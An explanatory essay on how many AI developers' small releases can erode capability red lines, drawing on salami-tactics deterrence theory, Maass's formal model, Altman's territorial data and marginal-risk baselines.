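# Threshold Creep: How Small Steps by Many AI Developers Wear Down a Line That a Deterrer Wants to Hold

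## What are salami tactics, and what would they look like in AI development?

Salami tactics are a way of gaining ground through repeated small moves, each too minor to provoke the response that the whole would. The phrase comes from Hungarian politics in the 1940s. Writers on strategy have since used it mostly about territory, as when one state edges a fence or patrol route forward and its neighbour must decide whether a few hundred metres are worth a fight. The same method can work against any line that somebody has promised to defend. Governments, companies and campaigners have begun to draw such lines for artificial intelligence (AI), usually at some level of capability or risk. Many organisations now build AI models, and together they could push the technology past a line without any one of them doing something that looked worth punishing.

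### Deterrence and thresholds

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making it a bad bargain for whoever is considering it. The article *Beyond deterrence* (2023) gives the traditional definition, under which a deterrer persuades an aggressor that the costs and risks of an action outweigh its benefits. It also follows the political scientist Glenn Snyder in dividing the practice in two. Deterrence by punishment threatens a cost far larger than anything the aggressor could win. Deterrence by denial lowers the odds that the act will succeed at all. Giving weapons to a threatened ally is denial, in an example from MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), while threatening economic sanctions in response to an invasion is punishment. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.)

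A deterrer has to say what threshold, or red line, will trigger its response. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three of them concern the line: nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing it, the deterrer can monitor it, and the deterrer can communicate it clearly. The other four are that the deterrer is able to respond, that it is willing to, that the penalty outweighs the prize, and that the other side weighs gains and losses.

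A threshold also implicitly permits everything short of it. The American economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that he will be safe if he stops. A patient challenger will therefore look for useful things to do short of the line. Nuclear deterrence mostly avoids this problem because, as Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a nuclear attack is a clear red line. A country has either suffered one or it has not, and few other lines are as clear.

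### The Hungarian salami

Mátyás Rákosi led Hungary's Communists after the Second World War. In the election of November 1945 his party won 17 per cent of the vote, against 56 per cent for the Smallholders' Party, and Soviet troops were in the country. *How we took over Hungary* (Rákosi 1952), a speech he gave to party members in February 1952, explains how the Communists got from there to sole power using what he called "Salami Tactics". They attacked the Smallholders piece by piece rather than as a whole, demanding that the party expel its worst "reactionaries". In March 1946, after more than 40,000 workers had demonstrated in Budapest, the Smallholders expelled 21 of their deputies. More demands and expulsions followed.

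Rákosi used the same approach on property. The Communists first asked only for government control of the banks, and later for the nationalisation of the largest ones. They nationalised industry in four or five phases over several years. Rákosi explained that his party estimated the likely reaction to each demand and opened with modest ones so that its opponents would not join forces. TIME, reporting the speech to American readers, described the method as "thin slice after thin slice". It also noted that the party made an exception for the secret police, which it insisted on from the first day and took full control of.

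This is the victor's flattering account of his own success, and the historian Mark Mazower does not believe it. In *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, an extract from his book *Dark Continent*, Mazower (1998) argues that commentators later imposed the pattern on muddled, opportunistic events. If he is right, the Hungarian case still shows a majority party losing its position piece by piece, but it is no longer evidence that this requires a plan. That matters a good deal for AI, where nobody supposes that the developers are following one.

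### Schelling's child

Schelling brought the phrase "salami tactics" into the study of Cold War strategy, and suggested that a child must have invented the tactic. A parent tells a boy not to go in the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which isn't quite being "in". The parent allows it, so he stands up, with no more of him under water than before. Then he wades around at the same depth, and then slightly deeper, arguing that it averages out. Soon the parent is shouting at him not to swim out of sight. Each step is small, and the parent keeps comparing it with the previous step instead of with staying out of the water.

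Schelling's explanation is that almost every commitment is vague in its details. Sometimes governments are vague on purpose. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration said that it might or might not defend the island of Quemoy, depending on whether an attack there looked like the prelude to an assault on Taiwan. More often, commitments are vague because nobody can list every case in advance. No country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. Schelling wrote that there is "some threshold below which the commitment is just not operative", and added that even this threshold is usually unclear.

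This lets a state probe the line, for example by stopping a convoy or flying a plane over a border. If it meets resistance, it pretends that the act was an accident or that a junior official acted without orders. The pretence heads off a reaction and spares the state from backing down in public. If nobody objects, the state does it again on a larger scale, and the first trespass becomes a precedent.

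Salami tactics work best where no sharp break separates a minor offence from a major one. The intruder can then start below the level that would provoke a reaction and gradually increase the pressure. Small violations of a truce grow into large ones, Schelling wrote, "and the day never comes when the camel's back breaks under a single straw". He thought the tactic could fail, however. The Soviet Union used it in Cuba for a long time before discovering in 1962 that the United States would tolerate only so much. The Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to draw an American response. Schelling also thought that fewer people would try the tactic against a deterrer known to overreact occasionally.

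### The fait accompli

Each step in salami tactics is a small fait accompli, a change made without the other side's consent, which the other side must then either accept or take on the burden of reversing. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) builds its definition on this idea. A fait accompli need not be small or gradual. *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (Jackson, 2016) cites the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser, who nationalised the Suez Canal in a single act in 1956. Faits accomplis are also common. Maass cites a count by the political scientist Dan Altman, who found that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat.

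It works because it changes who has to start a fight. Before the act, the deterrer has announced the line and laid the minefield, and it can wait, because any clash will start with the challenger's decision to advance. Once the challenger has taken the ground, the deterrer must start the fight or accept the result. "The former defender is now the potential challenger", as Snyder and his co-author Paul Diesing put it in a passage that Maass quotes.

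The deterrer's task has also become harder, because it must now reverse a step instead of preventing one. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps someone from starting something, from what he called compellence, which makes someone do something. He observed that "Stop where you are" is a simple demand, whereas "Go back" leaves open how far. A demand to go back also needs a deadline, or the other side can wait. For an AI regulator, this is the difference between telling a company not to release a model and telling it to withdraw one that customers already use. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, even compellence fails because the developer cannot recall the copies, though the deterrer can still punish the developer.

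### Ten small releases

In an invented AI example, a government announces that it will penalise any developer whose model makes it "substantially easier" to break into a hospital's computer network. Its testers have a set of 100 intrusion tasks, and the best model on the market completes 20 of them. Over the next eighteen months ten developers release one model each, and each model completes four more tasks than the best one before it. Two runs of the test on the same model can differ by five tasks.

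The first release scores 24, which could be noise. The fifth scores 40, and its developer correctly points out that a competitor already sells a model that scores 36. When the eighth scores 52, the officials argue seriously about whether to act, because the best score has more than doubled since the announcement. But this developer added four tasks, as the seven before it did, and none of them was penalized. Its lawyers would ask why the government had singled it out. The tenth model scores 60, and the officials would have known how to respond if a single company had jumped there from 20 in one release.

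The ten developers did not lie, disguise probes as accidents, or speak to one another. Unlike the boy in Schelling's story, they did not know that they were getting away with something.

Real AI progress may have the same shape. One commonly proposed line is the point at which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and so build their own successors. MIRI objects that the speed-up AI gives researchers will grow smoothly, so "salami slicing" could leave a government with no moment at which it could justify saying that the line had been crossed. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match human performance across a wide variety of tasks. It says that AGI's arrival may turn out to be "neither discrete nor observable". *Crucial Considerations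 in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, goes further about systems well beyond human ability. It denies that there is any discrete threshold and holds that the important factor is how far one country's capabilities run ahead of another's.

### Passing the line and moving it

"Threshold creep" occurs when a threshold gradually loses its force because steps go unpunished. It can happen in two ways that are easy to confuse.

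Suppose the invented government had said it would punish any release scoring above 50. The eighth model, at 52, crosses that line. If the government does nothing, the limit is still 50, but the ninth and tenth developers have good reason to ignore it. Now suppose the government instead moves the line. After the seventh model, at 48, it decides that such scores have become ordinary and raises the limit to 70. All ten developers then comply with the rule throughout, but the public still faces the same model with a score of 60.

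An investigator would look for an unpunished breach in one case and an amendment in the other. The remedies differ too, because stricter enforcement doesn't stop a government from raising the line, and a ban on amendments doesn't make it enforce the line. Not every amendment is erosion. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) worried that red lines set too early could hold back useful work, and a government might raise its limit because hospitals had repaired their defences. An amendment is erosion if the government moved the line merely because models had reached it, rather than because the danger had fallen.

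When a rule uses a vague phrase like "substantially easier", an official who allows a 52 may not know whether they are overlooking a breach or reinterpreting the phrase.

Creep is more likely to take the form of moving the line when the same body sets the line and has to obey it. Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks that, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), define capability thresholds meant to trigger measures such as a pause in deployment. A company can revise its framework whenever it likes.

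### Who makes the threat

In the most drastic proposals, the deterrer is a rival state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI. The possible responses range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, and at the extreme to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Sabotaging the project is deterrence by denial, while attacking unrelated targets is deterrence by punishment. MIRI doubts that denial would do more than delay a determined state. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the premise that capable nations would probably threaten pre-emptive sabotage of any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival.

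Some people in Washington are discussing such ideas. A CNAS report recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which suggests that the United States has not settled when it would do so. The report, by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes has also raised the possibility of military strikes on Chinese data centres.

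A group of states could make the threat together. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a regime of restraint led by the United States and China, each bringing in its allies. The regime would probably need credible deterrence, meaning that states expect violations to be detected and to have consequences. It would become harder to arrange as AI development spread to more countries.

A home government or a regulator can use milder tools without risking a war, such as fining a developer, ordering it to withdraw a product or refusing it a license. But it may not have drawn a relevant line. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that where these jurisdictions prohibit anything about general-purpose AI, they mostly prohibit ways of using it. The international debate on red lines is largely about what models can do. Under a rule against misuse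 alone, all ten of the invented releases would be lawful, and the first offence would be the attack on a hospital.

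## Why does a deterrer let a single small step pass?

The officials in the hospital example may have let each release pass because the trouble of punishing it outweighed the harm that punishment could undo, not because they were timid or lazy. The political scientist Richard Maass analyzes this reasoning in *Salami Tactics*, using a formal model with one challenger and one rival.

He uses "salami tactics" more narrowly than most writers do. His definition requires a lasting rivalry as well as small faits accomplis, because a lost slice matters more when the same opponent may come back for another. It doesn't require a plan, or even success. A challenger who takes one slice hoping to take more is using salami tactics even if the rival prevents any further gains.

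### The deterrer's decision

The model has two moves. The challenger decides whether to take a step. If it does, the deterrer either accepts the result or retaliates. Retaliation can mean sanctions as well as war, whereas in many earlier models the victim could only fight or give in. Six quantities matter to the two sides.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| i | Influence that the challenger gains and the deterrer loses by the step | 2 per slice |
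| x | Further losses that the deterrer expects if the step stands | 0 to 18 |
| r | What retaliating costs the deterrer | 3 |
| v | Chance that retaliation reverses the step | 0.4 |
| c | What the step costs the challenger | 0.5 |
| u | Punishment that retaliation inflicts on the challenger | 4 |

A deterrer who accepts the step loses i now and expects to lose x later, so its total loss is i + x. A deterrer who retaliates pays r for certain. It also still loses i + x if the retaliation fails to reverse the step, which happens with probability 1 − v. It should therefore let the step pass when

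i + x < r + (1 − v)(i + x)

Subtracting (1 − v)(i + x) from both sides leaves

r > v(i + x)

The right-hand side is the loss the deterrer can expect to avoid by retaliating. If that is less than the cost of retaliating, the deterrer does better to tolerate the step.

The punishment u does not appear in this rule because Maass's deterrer gains nothing from hurting the challenger in itself. It retaliates only for the chance to undo the step and prevent the losses that would follow.

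### Ten slices

Suppose a challenger wants something it can divide into ten slices, each worth 2 to both sides. If it takes one slice and the deterrer expects it to take no more, retaliating would save the deterrer 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average but lose it 3, so the deterrer does not retaliate. If the challenger takes all ten slices at once, retaliating would save 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average, so the deterrer fights back. The break-even loss is 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5, so this deterrer would accept losing three slices at once (worth 6) but not four (worth 8).

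Now suppose that the challenger takes only the first slice, but the deterrer expects the other nine to follow. Then i is 2 and x is 18, and retaliating would again save 0.4 × 20 = 8. The deterrer punishes the first slice exactly as it would have punished the seizure of the whole. The slice is the same size as before, and only the deterrer's expectation of further slices has changed.

The deterrer does not have to be sure that more slices will follow before it retaliates. If it thinks that either all nine will follow or none will, it should retaliate when it puts the chance of all nine above about 31 per cent and let the first slice pass when it puts the chance lower.

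Even a deterrer who expects the worst will eventually stop resisting, because fewer slices remain to be saved. At the seventh slice, four are left to lose, including the seventh, and retaliating saves 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, which is just enough to justify it. At the eighth it saves only 2.4, so a deterrer who has lost the first seven should let the last three go.

### When the challenger can expect to get away with it

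The challenger has its own forecast of what will follow. Maass gives it a separate figure, written here as xₛ, for the further gains it hopes for. It also has to guess the chance, p, that the deterrer will let the step pass. It pays c whatever happens, suffers u only if the deterrer retaliates, and loses its gains only if the retaliation works. It should take the step when

(1 − v(1 − p))(i + xₛ) > c + (1 − p)u

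The first bracketed term is the chance that the challenger keeps what it took. With the figures in the table and no further gains expected, a slice worth 2 is worth taking if the challenger thinks the deterrer is more than 69 per cent likely to do nothing.

For a challenger who is certain of getting away with it, the condition simplifies to i + xₛ > c. The step must therefore be worth more than c − xₛ to justify the effort and, by the deterrer's rule, less than r/v − x to avoid retaliation. In the example, with no further steps in view, any step worth between 0.5 and 7.5 meets both requirements. Maass's five conditions widen this range. Three raise the upper limit: retaliating would hurt the deterrer, it is unlikely to reverse the step, and the deterrer has little fear of further losses. The other two lower the bottom limit: the step takes little effort, and the challenger expects it to open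 the way to more.

A challenger who knew the upper limit exactly would take the largest step that fits under it. *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Hastey, 2020) describes a 1995 model by the political scientist James Fearon that has this result. When both sides know each other's strength and resolve, the dissatisfied state seizes just less than its opponent would fight for. In practice the challenger has to guess at r and v, which is a reason to take smaller steps.

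Maass finds all five conditions in the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. Spain could not risk a war, because its American empire was in revolt and Britain had secured an agreement among the European powers to deny it military aid. The steps required very little from the United States. In 1810 President James Madison sent a single agent, William Wykoff, to encourage the people of West Florida to break away. Rebels took the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and Madison annexed the district a month later. American forces captured Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine, which left Spain with very little authority to restore. Meanwhile the Americans offered to respect a firm border with Spanish Mexico, and Spain ceded Florida in 1819. Six years later John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated the cession, told his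 envoy to approach Mexico about moving that border.

The Florida case illustrates the model well but is a weak test of it. Maass chose Florida, and his second case of Russia in Georgia and Ukraine, because they fit the kind of situation the model describes. He says he left out states that could have used salami tactics and chose not to. Nobody has an independent measure of v or x for Spain in 1818 either.

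The model also allows for a challenger who expects punishment and goes ahead anyway. With p at zero, the condition becomes (1 − v)(i + xₛ) > c + u. For a challenger in the example who hopes for all ten slices, the left side is 0.6 × 20 = 12 and the right side is 4.5, so the deterrer would have to raise the punishment from 4 to more than 11.5 to deter it. Maass reads Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 this way. Vladimir Putin probably foresaw sanctions and judged that Crimea was worth them, although he may not have foreseen how much they would hurt once oil prices fell. By the end of 2015 his prime minister estimated the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion, and Russia still held Crimea.

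This second route makes the theory harder to refute. The theory can explain an unpunished challenge by assuming the challenger expected no retaliation, and a punished one by assuming the challenger thought the prize was worth the penalty. The model is more useful for showing which estimates matter than for predicting who will take what.

### What the step foretells

The most important estimate is x, and the challenger has a strong incentive to keep it low. After Jackson's campaign, President James Monroe rebuked him strongly enough to convince the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, that Jackson had acted on his own. Adams then used Jackson's seizures to pressure Onís, warning him that without a quick deal "Spain would not have the possession of Florida to give us".

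In the bargaining models that Hastey reviews, a state whose power is growing does better to hide large ambitions until it is stronger, because revealing them early could provoke an attack while its opponent can still win. The opponent therefore can't tell from early good behaviour whether the state's aims are modest or vast.

China's conduct at sea shows how hard it can be to interpret a small step. In March 2011 two Chinese patrol vessels almost rammed a Philippine survey ship near Reed Bank, in the South China Sea. Some analysts attribute such incidents to local commanders and competing agencies, which would make a single incident a poor guide to national policy. Hastey doubts this explanation because the Chinese embassy in Manila immediately restated China's claim to the area and the ambassador later defended the patrol as an exercise of jurisdiction. Yet he also reports that China has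 sought negotiated settlements in at least 22 territorial disputes since 1989, often giving up at least half of the land. Officials in Manila could therefore have justified either a high or a low estimate of x.

Deterrers could also overestimate how far the other side means to go. Maass lists several reasons why leaders in a rivalry do this, including the strain of a crisis and the habit of blaming an opponent's unwelcome acts on hostility instead of circumstance. Deterrers who make this mistake will sometimes retaliate against a small step that the other side intended to be its last.

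The model treats x as a number that the deterrer already has, but the losses a deterrer expects later depend partly on what it expects to do later. An official who is sure that the government will punish the third slice has less reason to punish the first, since there will be no long series of losses to prevent. When the third slice comes, the same official or a successor can reason the same way about the fifth. Officials can be rational and well informed and still let each slice pass if they are too confident in the resolve of whoever holds the job next.

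### The record of land grabs

If small steps are hard to punish, states that want territory should prefer to take it in small pieces, and they do. Dan Altman has spent more than a decade collecting cases. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, distinguishes three ways of taking something, using the example of an armed criminal who wants a rich man's wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take it (brute force), threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over (coercion), or grab it and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back (a fait accompli).

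Altman sorted territorial gains between 1918 and 2017 into three corresponding groups: attempts to conquer whole states, cessions under threat, and seizures of small parts of states. The nine-to-one ratio of faits accomplis to coercion compares gains in the last two groups, so it does not give the odds that a particular grab will succeed. The ratio also depends on inferring intention from scale, since Altman counts the seizure of a small area as a fait accompli.

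By his count, states seized islands 36 times between 1918 and 2018, and only the Argentine seizure of the Falklands led to war. No third party fired a shot to defend the victim in any of these cases. This matters to any deterrer who promises to protect somebody else, because the deterrer usually has even less at stake in a small island than its owner does.

Challengers also choose where to act. Altman (2015), in his doctoral dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. He argues that grabs are more likely in such places because it is easier to gain ground there without starting a war. The two-thirds figure would be stronger evidence with a count of the grey areas that nobody seized, because states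 may simply quarrel more often over land whose ownership is unclear. Altman's case studies of the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis, which draw on declassified documents, also support his argument. They describe both sides looking for gaps in the other's red lines, where they could take as much as possible without openly firing.

Altman's later article, *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), challenges the common view that an international norm against conquest has nearly ended it. Attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but seizures of small areas with few people and no defending garrison did not decline. Altman concludes that the real constraint is on aggression likely to cause a war, and that states can still change borders on a small enough scale. Maass's rule would produce roughly this pattern, with deterrence holding against large seizures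 and failing against small ones.

Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 2024 and covers 175 attempts at conquest. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a summary from the Dartmouth College institute where he was once a fellow, the fait accompli is now the predominant mode of conquest. Although most small grabs pass quietly, the book finds that miscalculated faits accomplis have started many of the wars since 1945. It also finds that the motives are often national image, domestic politics or the ambitions of military officers. A grab that an officer wanted for his own career is weak evidence of whether his government will want another, which makes x even harder to estimate.

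Deterrers don't always give in. The American army officer Brandon Colas, drawing on Altman's research, counts 65 limited seizures of territory since 1945 and only four attempts to absorb an entire state. His *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (2022) reports that a vigorous military response while a grab is under way often defeats it. He also notes that most grabs since 1990 have taken place where there was no garrison. In Maass's terms, v is higher in the first hours than after the challenger has dug in. Colas's finding may overstate how well a vigorous response works, since governments are more likely to respond vigorously where they already expect to win.

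Altman's records show how states take territory when they try to, but a state that saw patrol boats around an island and stayed home does not appear in them. The records therefore cannot show how many small steps a firm deterrer prevented.

### Taking first and talking later

Maass explains why the deterrer lets the step pass. It is less obvious why the challenger doesn't just ask for what it wants, since a deterrer who would accept losing an island should also be willing to negotiate over it. Ahmer Tarar, another political scientist, offered an answer in a 2016 model. As Hastey describes it, one state holds something divisible, such as territory, and a dissatisfied state can either open negotiations or seize a share.

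One reason to seize is what theorists call a commitment problem, a promise that nobody can believe because the promiser would gain by breaking it. Suppose the challenger demands an undefended island. The owner now knows the island is in danger and can use the weeks of talks to land troops there. It could promise not to, but as Jackson summarises the argument, the challenger does not believe the owner will refrain from military preparations that would make the grab harder or impossible, so it grabs first. Tarar's other reason is that neither side knows how much the other would sacrifice in a fight. Some of these grabs end in war, and an owner who sees one coming may attack first.

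Tarar's model covers a single dispute with a fixed balance of power, so the challenger cannot take a second slice. Hastey adds a balance that shifts towards the challenger. He concludes that even a modest shift can set off faits accomplis if the challenger loses little enough by making them. He also concludes that the option of grabbing makes a preventive war by the declining state more likely, because it lowers the value of continuing to talk.

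A deterrer can lose its reason to resist much sooner if each slice it gives up shifts power against it. In the ten-slice example, a deterrer that expects to lose every remaining slice has reason to resist up to the seventh slice if r, its loss from retaliating, stays at 3. If each slice it gives up raises r by 1, it has reason to resist only up to the third. At the fourth, it would lose 6 by retaliating and save 0.4 × 14 = 5.6. A deterrer that waits for the pattern to become clear may therefore find that retaliation is no longer worthwhile. This case most resembles competition between states over AI, where each advance might make the leader harder to sabotage.

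### From territory to technology

None of these cases concerns AI, so we shouldn't expect small AI steps to succeed nine times for every concession won by a threat. The logic applies to AI better than the numbers do, but it also needs changes.

Maass assumes that whatever the challenger gains, the deterrer loses, which is a fair description of a border dispute. But a new AI model usually brings its developer revenue and gives customers something they want, while adding some risk that the government must worry about. The government may also gain from the release, through taxes or by using the model itself. Its net loss from a single step could therefore be close to zero, which would make the step even harder to punish than the seizure of a slice of land.

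Reversal also works differently. For an open-weight model, which nobody can recall, v is zero. Put zero into Maass's rule and the deterrer never retaliates, however much it fears the next release. This looks wrong, and the reason is an assumption buried in the formula. The model has retaliation save the deterrer from future losses only if it also undoes the present step. A heavy fine might do nothing about the copies already in circulation and still persuade the developer not to release a stronger model next year. If w is the chance that punishment prevents the later steps, the deterrer should let the present one pass when

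r > vi + wx

With v at 0, w at 0.4 and x at 18, the deterrer saves 7.2 by punishing and loses 3, so punishing is worthwhile. The only reason to punish an irreversible step is therefore what the punishment prevents.

The cost of retaliating, r, depends heavily on who is threatening whom. Between nuclear-armed states, r includes the risk of war, and the comparison with Crimea or the Falklands is reasonable. A regulator dealing with a company in its own country can punish it through courts and legal powers, so r is a small fraction of that size. The regulator can also reduce Tarar's commitment problem by requiring developers to report a model before they release it, which no state can require of a hostile neighbour. But a deterrer can usually tell who occupies an island, while the hospital officials could not tell a four-point gain from noise in their test.

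The largest difference is in x. Spain and the Philippines each had to judge what one opponent meant to do next, and their diplomats could study its speeches, past treaties and military budget for clues. If a single company had made all ten releases in the hospital example, the officials could have asked it for its plans and punished it for the series. But ten companies made them, and the officials could have learned almost nothing about the other nine from the first developer's intentions.

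## What changes when the small steps come from many developers?

The ten developers in the hospital example wore down the government's rule while competing for customers. This is collective erosion, threshold creep that many developers produce together, with or without a shared plan. To the officials it would look just like salami tactics, but Maass's definition mostly excludes it, and the differences affect what a deterrer can do.

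### Erosion without a challenger

*Salami Tactics* builds its definition from four features: an enduring rivalry, faits accomplis, limited scope and the prospect of repetition.

Maass uses "rivalry" to mean a long competition among the same actors, who count each gain for one side as a loss for the other. That relationship is missing between AI developers and a regulator. Developers have it with each other, since a company that releases a better model is trying to take customers from its competitors, while the regulator is a bystander who bears some of the risk. The developers also change, since one could go bankrupt after its only release and a start-up could make the next. The exception is a deterrer that is itself a rival state. If American officials threatened Chinese AI projects, the developers would belong to the rival, and the rivalry would be present to the extent that Beijing directed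 them.

A release is still a kind of fait accompli, but Maass requires the change to the status quo to be deliberate. Each developer in the example deliberately released a model, though none intended to raise the best score from 20 to 60.

Maass's challenger keeps each step small to avoid retaliation, but the developers' steps are small because models improve only so much between releases. Since the developers aren't trying to stay below the point that would provoke retaliation, one of them could pass it by accident and give the government the kind of clear offence that a careful challenger avoids.

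A group of developers can take repeated steps even if no member takes more than one, as when ten developers made one release each. Maass stresses that salami tactics are a policy, not an outcome. Collective erosion is an outcome that may have no policy behind it.

A deterrer therefore has no single challenger to warn off after the first probe. Each unpunished release shows the other nine developers what the government will tolerate, even though none of them is probing. Schelling argued in *The Art of Commitment* that the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision, a phrase he took from accident law. When ten developers take small steps, no one of them ever clearly has that chance.

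Spain faced something similar in Florida, alongside the deliberate American campaign. In the summer of 1817 the Scottish adventurer Gregor MacGregor seized Amelia Island and declared a republic. After his men abandoned it, the French corsair Louis-Michel Aury took it in the name of independent Mexico. The two had different flags and different aims. President Monroe then sent troops to remove the intruders and used the disorder to declare Spain's authority there "completely extinct". Even if Spain had fully deterred Washington, it could still have lost much of its hold on the island to men like these.

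### Diluted punishment

Maass's model has one challenger. In the example with ten slices, a deterrer who expected that challenger to take them all had good reason to punish the first, because the deterrer would give up 3 to save 8 on average. The extension below, which is not Maass's, keeps the same total but divides the later slices equally among N developers, including the one that has just moved.

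Punishing that developer may undo its step and stop its own later ones, but these are now worth only i + x/N. The remaining x(N − 1)/N lies with developers whom the deterrer has not touched. Punishment affects them only by example. If s is the spillover, meaning the share of the others' future steps that punishing one developer prevents, then punishing is worthwhile only when

r < v(i + x/N) + s·x(N − 1)/N

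With the earlier values (i = 2, x = 18, v = 0.4, r = 3) and ten developers, the first term is 0.4 × 3.8 = 1.52. That is about half the cost of retaliating, so a deterrer who ignored the example it was setting would let the step pass. The second term is 16.2 × s, so retaliating is worthwhile only if the spillover s is above about 9 per cent.

| Developers sharing the later steps | Saved by stopping the punished developer | Spillover needed |
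|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | none |
| 3 | 3.2 | none |
| 4 | 2.6 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 9% |
| 30 | 1.0 | 11% |

Most of the damage comes from the first few additional developers. Going from one developer to four removes the deterrer's reason to punish a developer solely to influence that developer's conduct, while going from ten to thirty has little effect. In this example, the requirement never rises above about 12 per cent, however many developers there are. Only evidence from real enforcement can show whether regulators achieve nine per cent, though it may not sound like much.

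Punishing an open-weight release is harder to justify. Nobody can undo the release, so v is zero and the first term disappears. The effect on other developers is then the only reason to punish under this formula, and the spillover has to exceed 3 ÷ 16.2, or about 19 per cent. If the deterrer also counts the 40 per cent chance, used earlier, that a fine prevents the punished developer's own later steps, the required spillover falls to about 14 per cent.

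In the formula, the total number of steps stays fixed as the number of developers grows. More developers would probably take more steps in total, which would raise x and make a strong example more valuable. Spillover could also be negative. If the government forces one company's model off the market, that company's customers will go to the other nine, which will then have more money and more reason to release.

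Punishing everyone is not an easy solution. If all ten developers have taken their slice and the deterrer loses 3 each time it retaliates, it loses 30 to save 8. For retaliation to be worthwhile, it would have to lose less than 0.8 per case. A regulator with a standard fine might manage that, but a state threatening sabotage could not.

### The shared baseline

When there are many developers, punishment works less well, and so does the comparison that officials and companies use to decide whether a step is small.

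Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what available models already make possible. Under a shared baseline, developers and officials compare each new model with the riskiest one anyone has released. This seems reasonable for a single release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities.

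Suppose a rule allows each release to be up to 5 per cent riskier than the riskiest model available (the figure is invented). One developer making three releases can multiply the risk by 1.05³, or 1.16. If ten developers make three releases each, one after another, the multiplier can reach 1.05³⁰, or 4.3, even though no company ever added more than 5 per cent at a time.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls this "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise warns that using existing models as the baseline could make overall risk grow exponentially.

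The 4.3 multiplier depends on the order of release. If all ten developers released on the same day, each would compare its model with the same older one, and after three such rounds the riskiest model would be only 16 per cent worse than at the start. If only one release in three set a new record for risk, the multiplier would be 1.63. If each developer had to compare its model with its own previous one, it would be 1.16 again, whatever order they released in. The shared baseline does harm by letting each developer's step build on the others' steps.

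A limit on each release also doesn't control how fast the total risk grows. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can get around the limit by splitting an unacceptable increase into smaller ones. It adds that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1 per cent in a month, the total rises by about 10 per cent.

The alternative is a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. The second 5 per cent step would break the rule under that baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares the two approaches and warns that, under a moving baseline, each model can look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. However, the Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer whose competitors keep weaker safeguards, and that it ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI.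 For example, hospitals may have better or worse defences than they had in 2023.

European transport regulation has a moving baseline that works better than the one used for AI models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that its principle, known by the French acronym GAMAB, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. When a railway introduces a safer signalling system, the standard for the next one becomes stricter. AI models are instead compared with the riskiest product on the market, so each release can loosen the standard.

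Nobody can measure a model's risk to within 5 per cent, and risk cannot compound for ever. The calculation shows how much risk a rule would permit, and actual releases might add far less. But poor measurement makes the rule harder to enforce, because a developer that adds 10 per cent can sincerely report 5.

### Drift that nobody intends

A moving baseline can mislead an organisation even without competitors. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the seals. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added a heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Some engineers warned about the cold weather before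 the final launch, but they lacked the data to persuade the managers.

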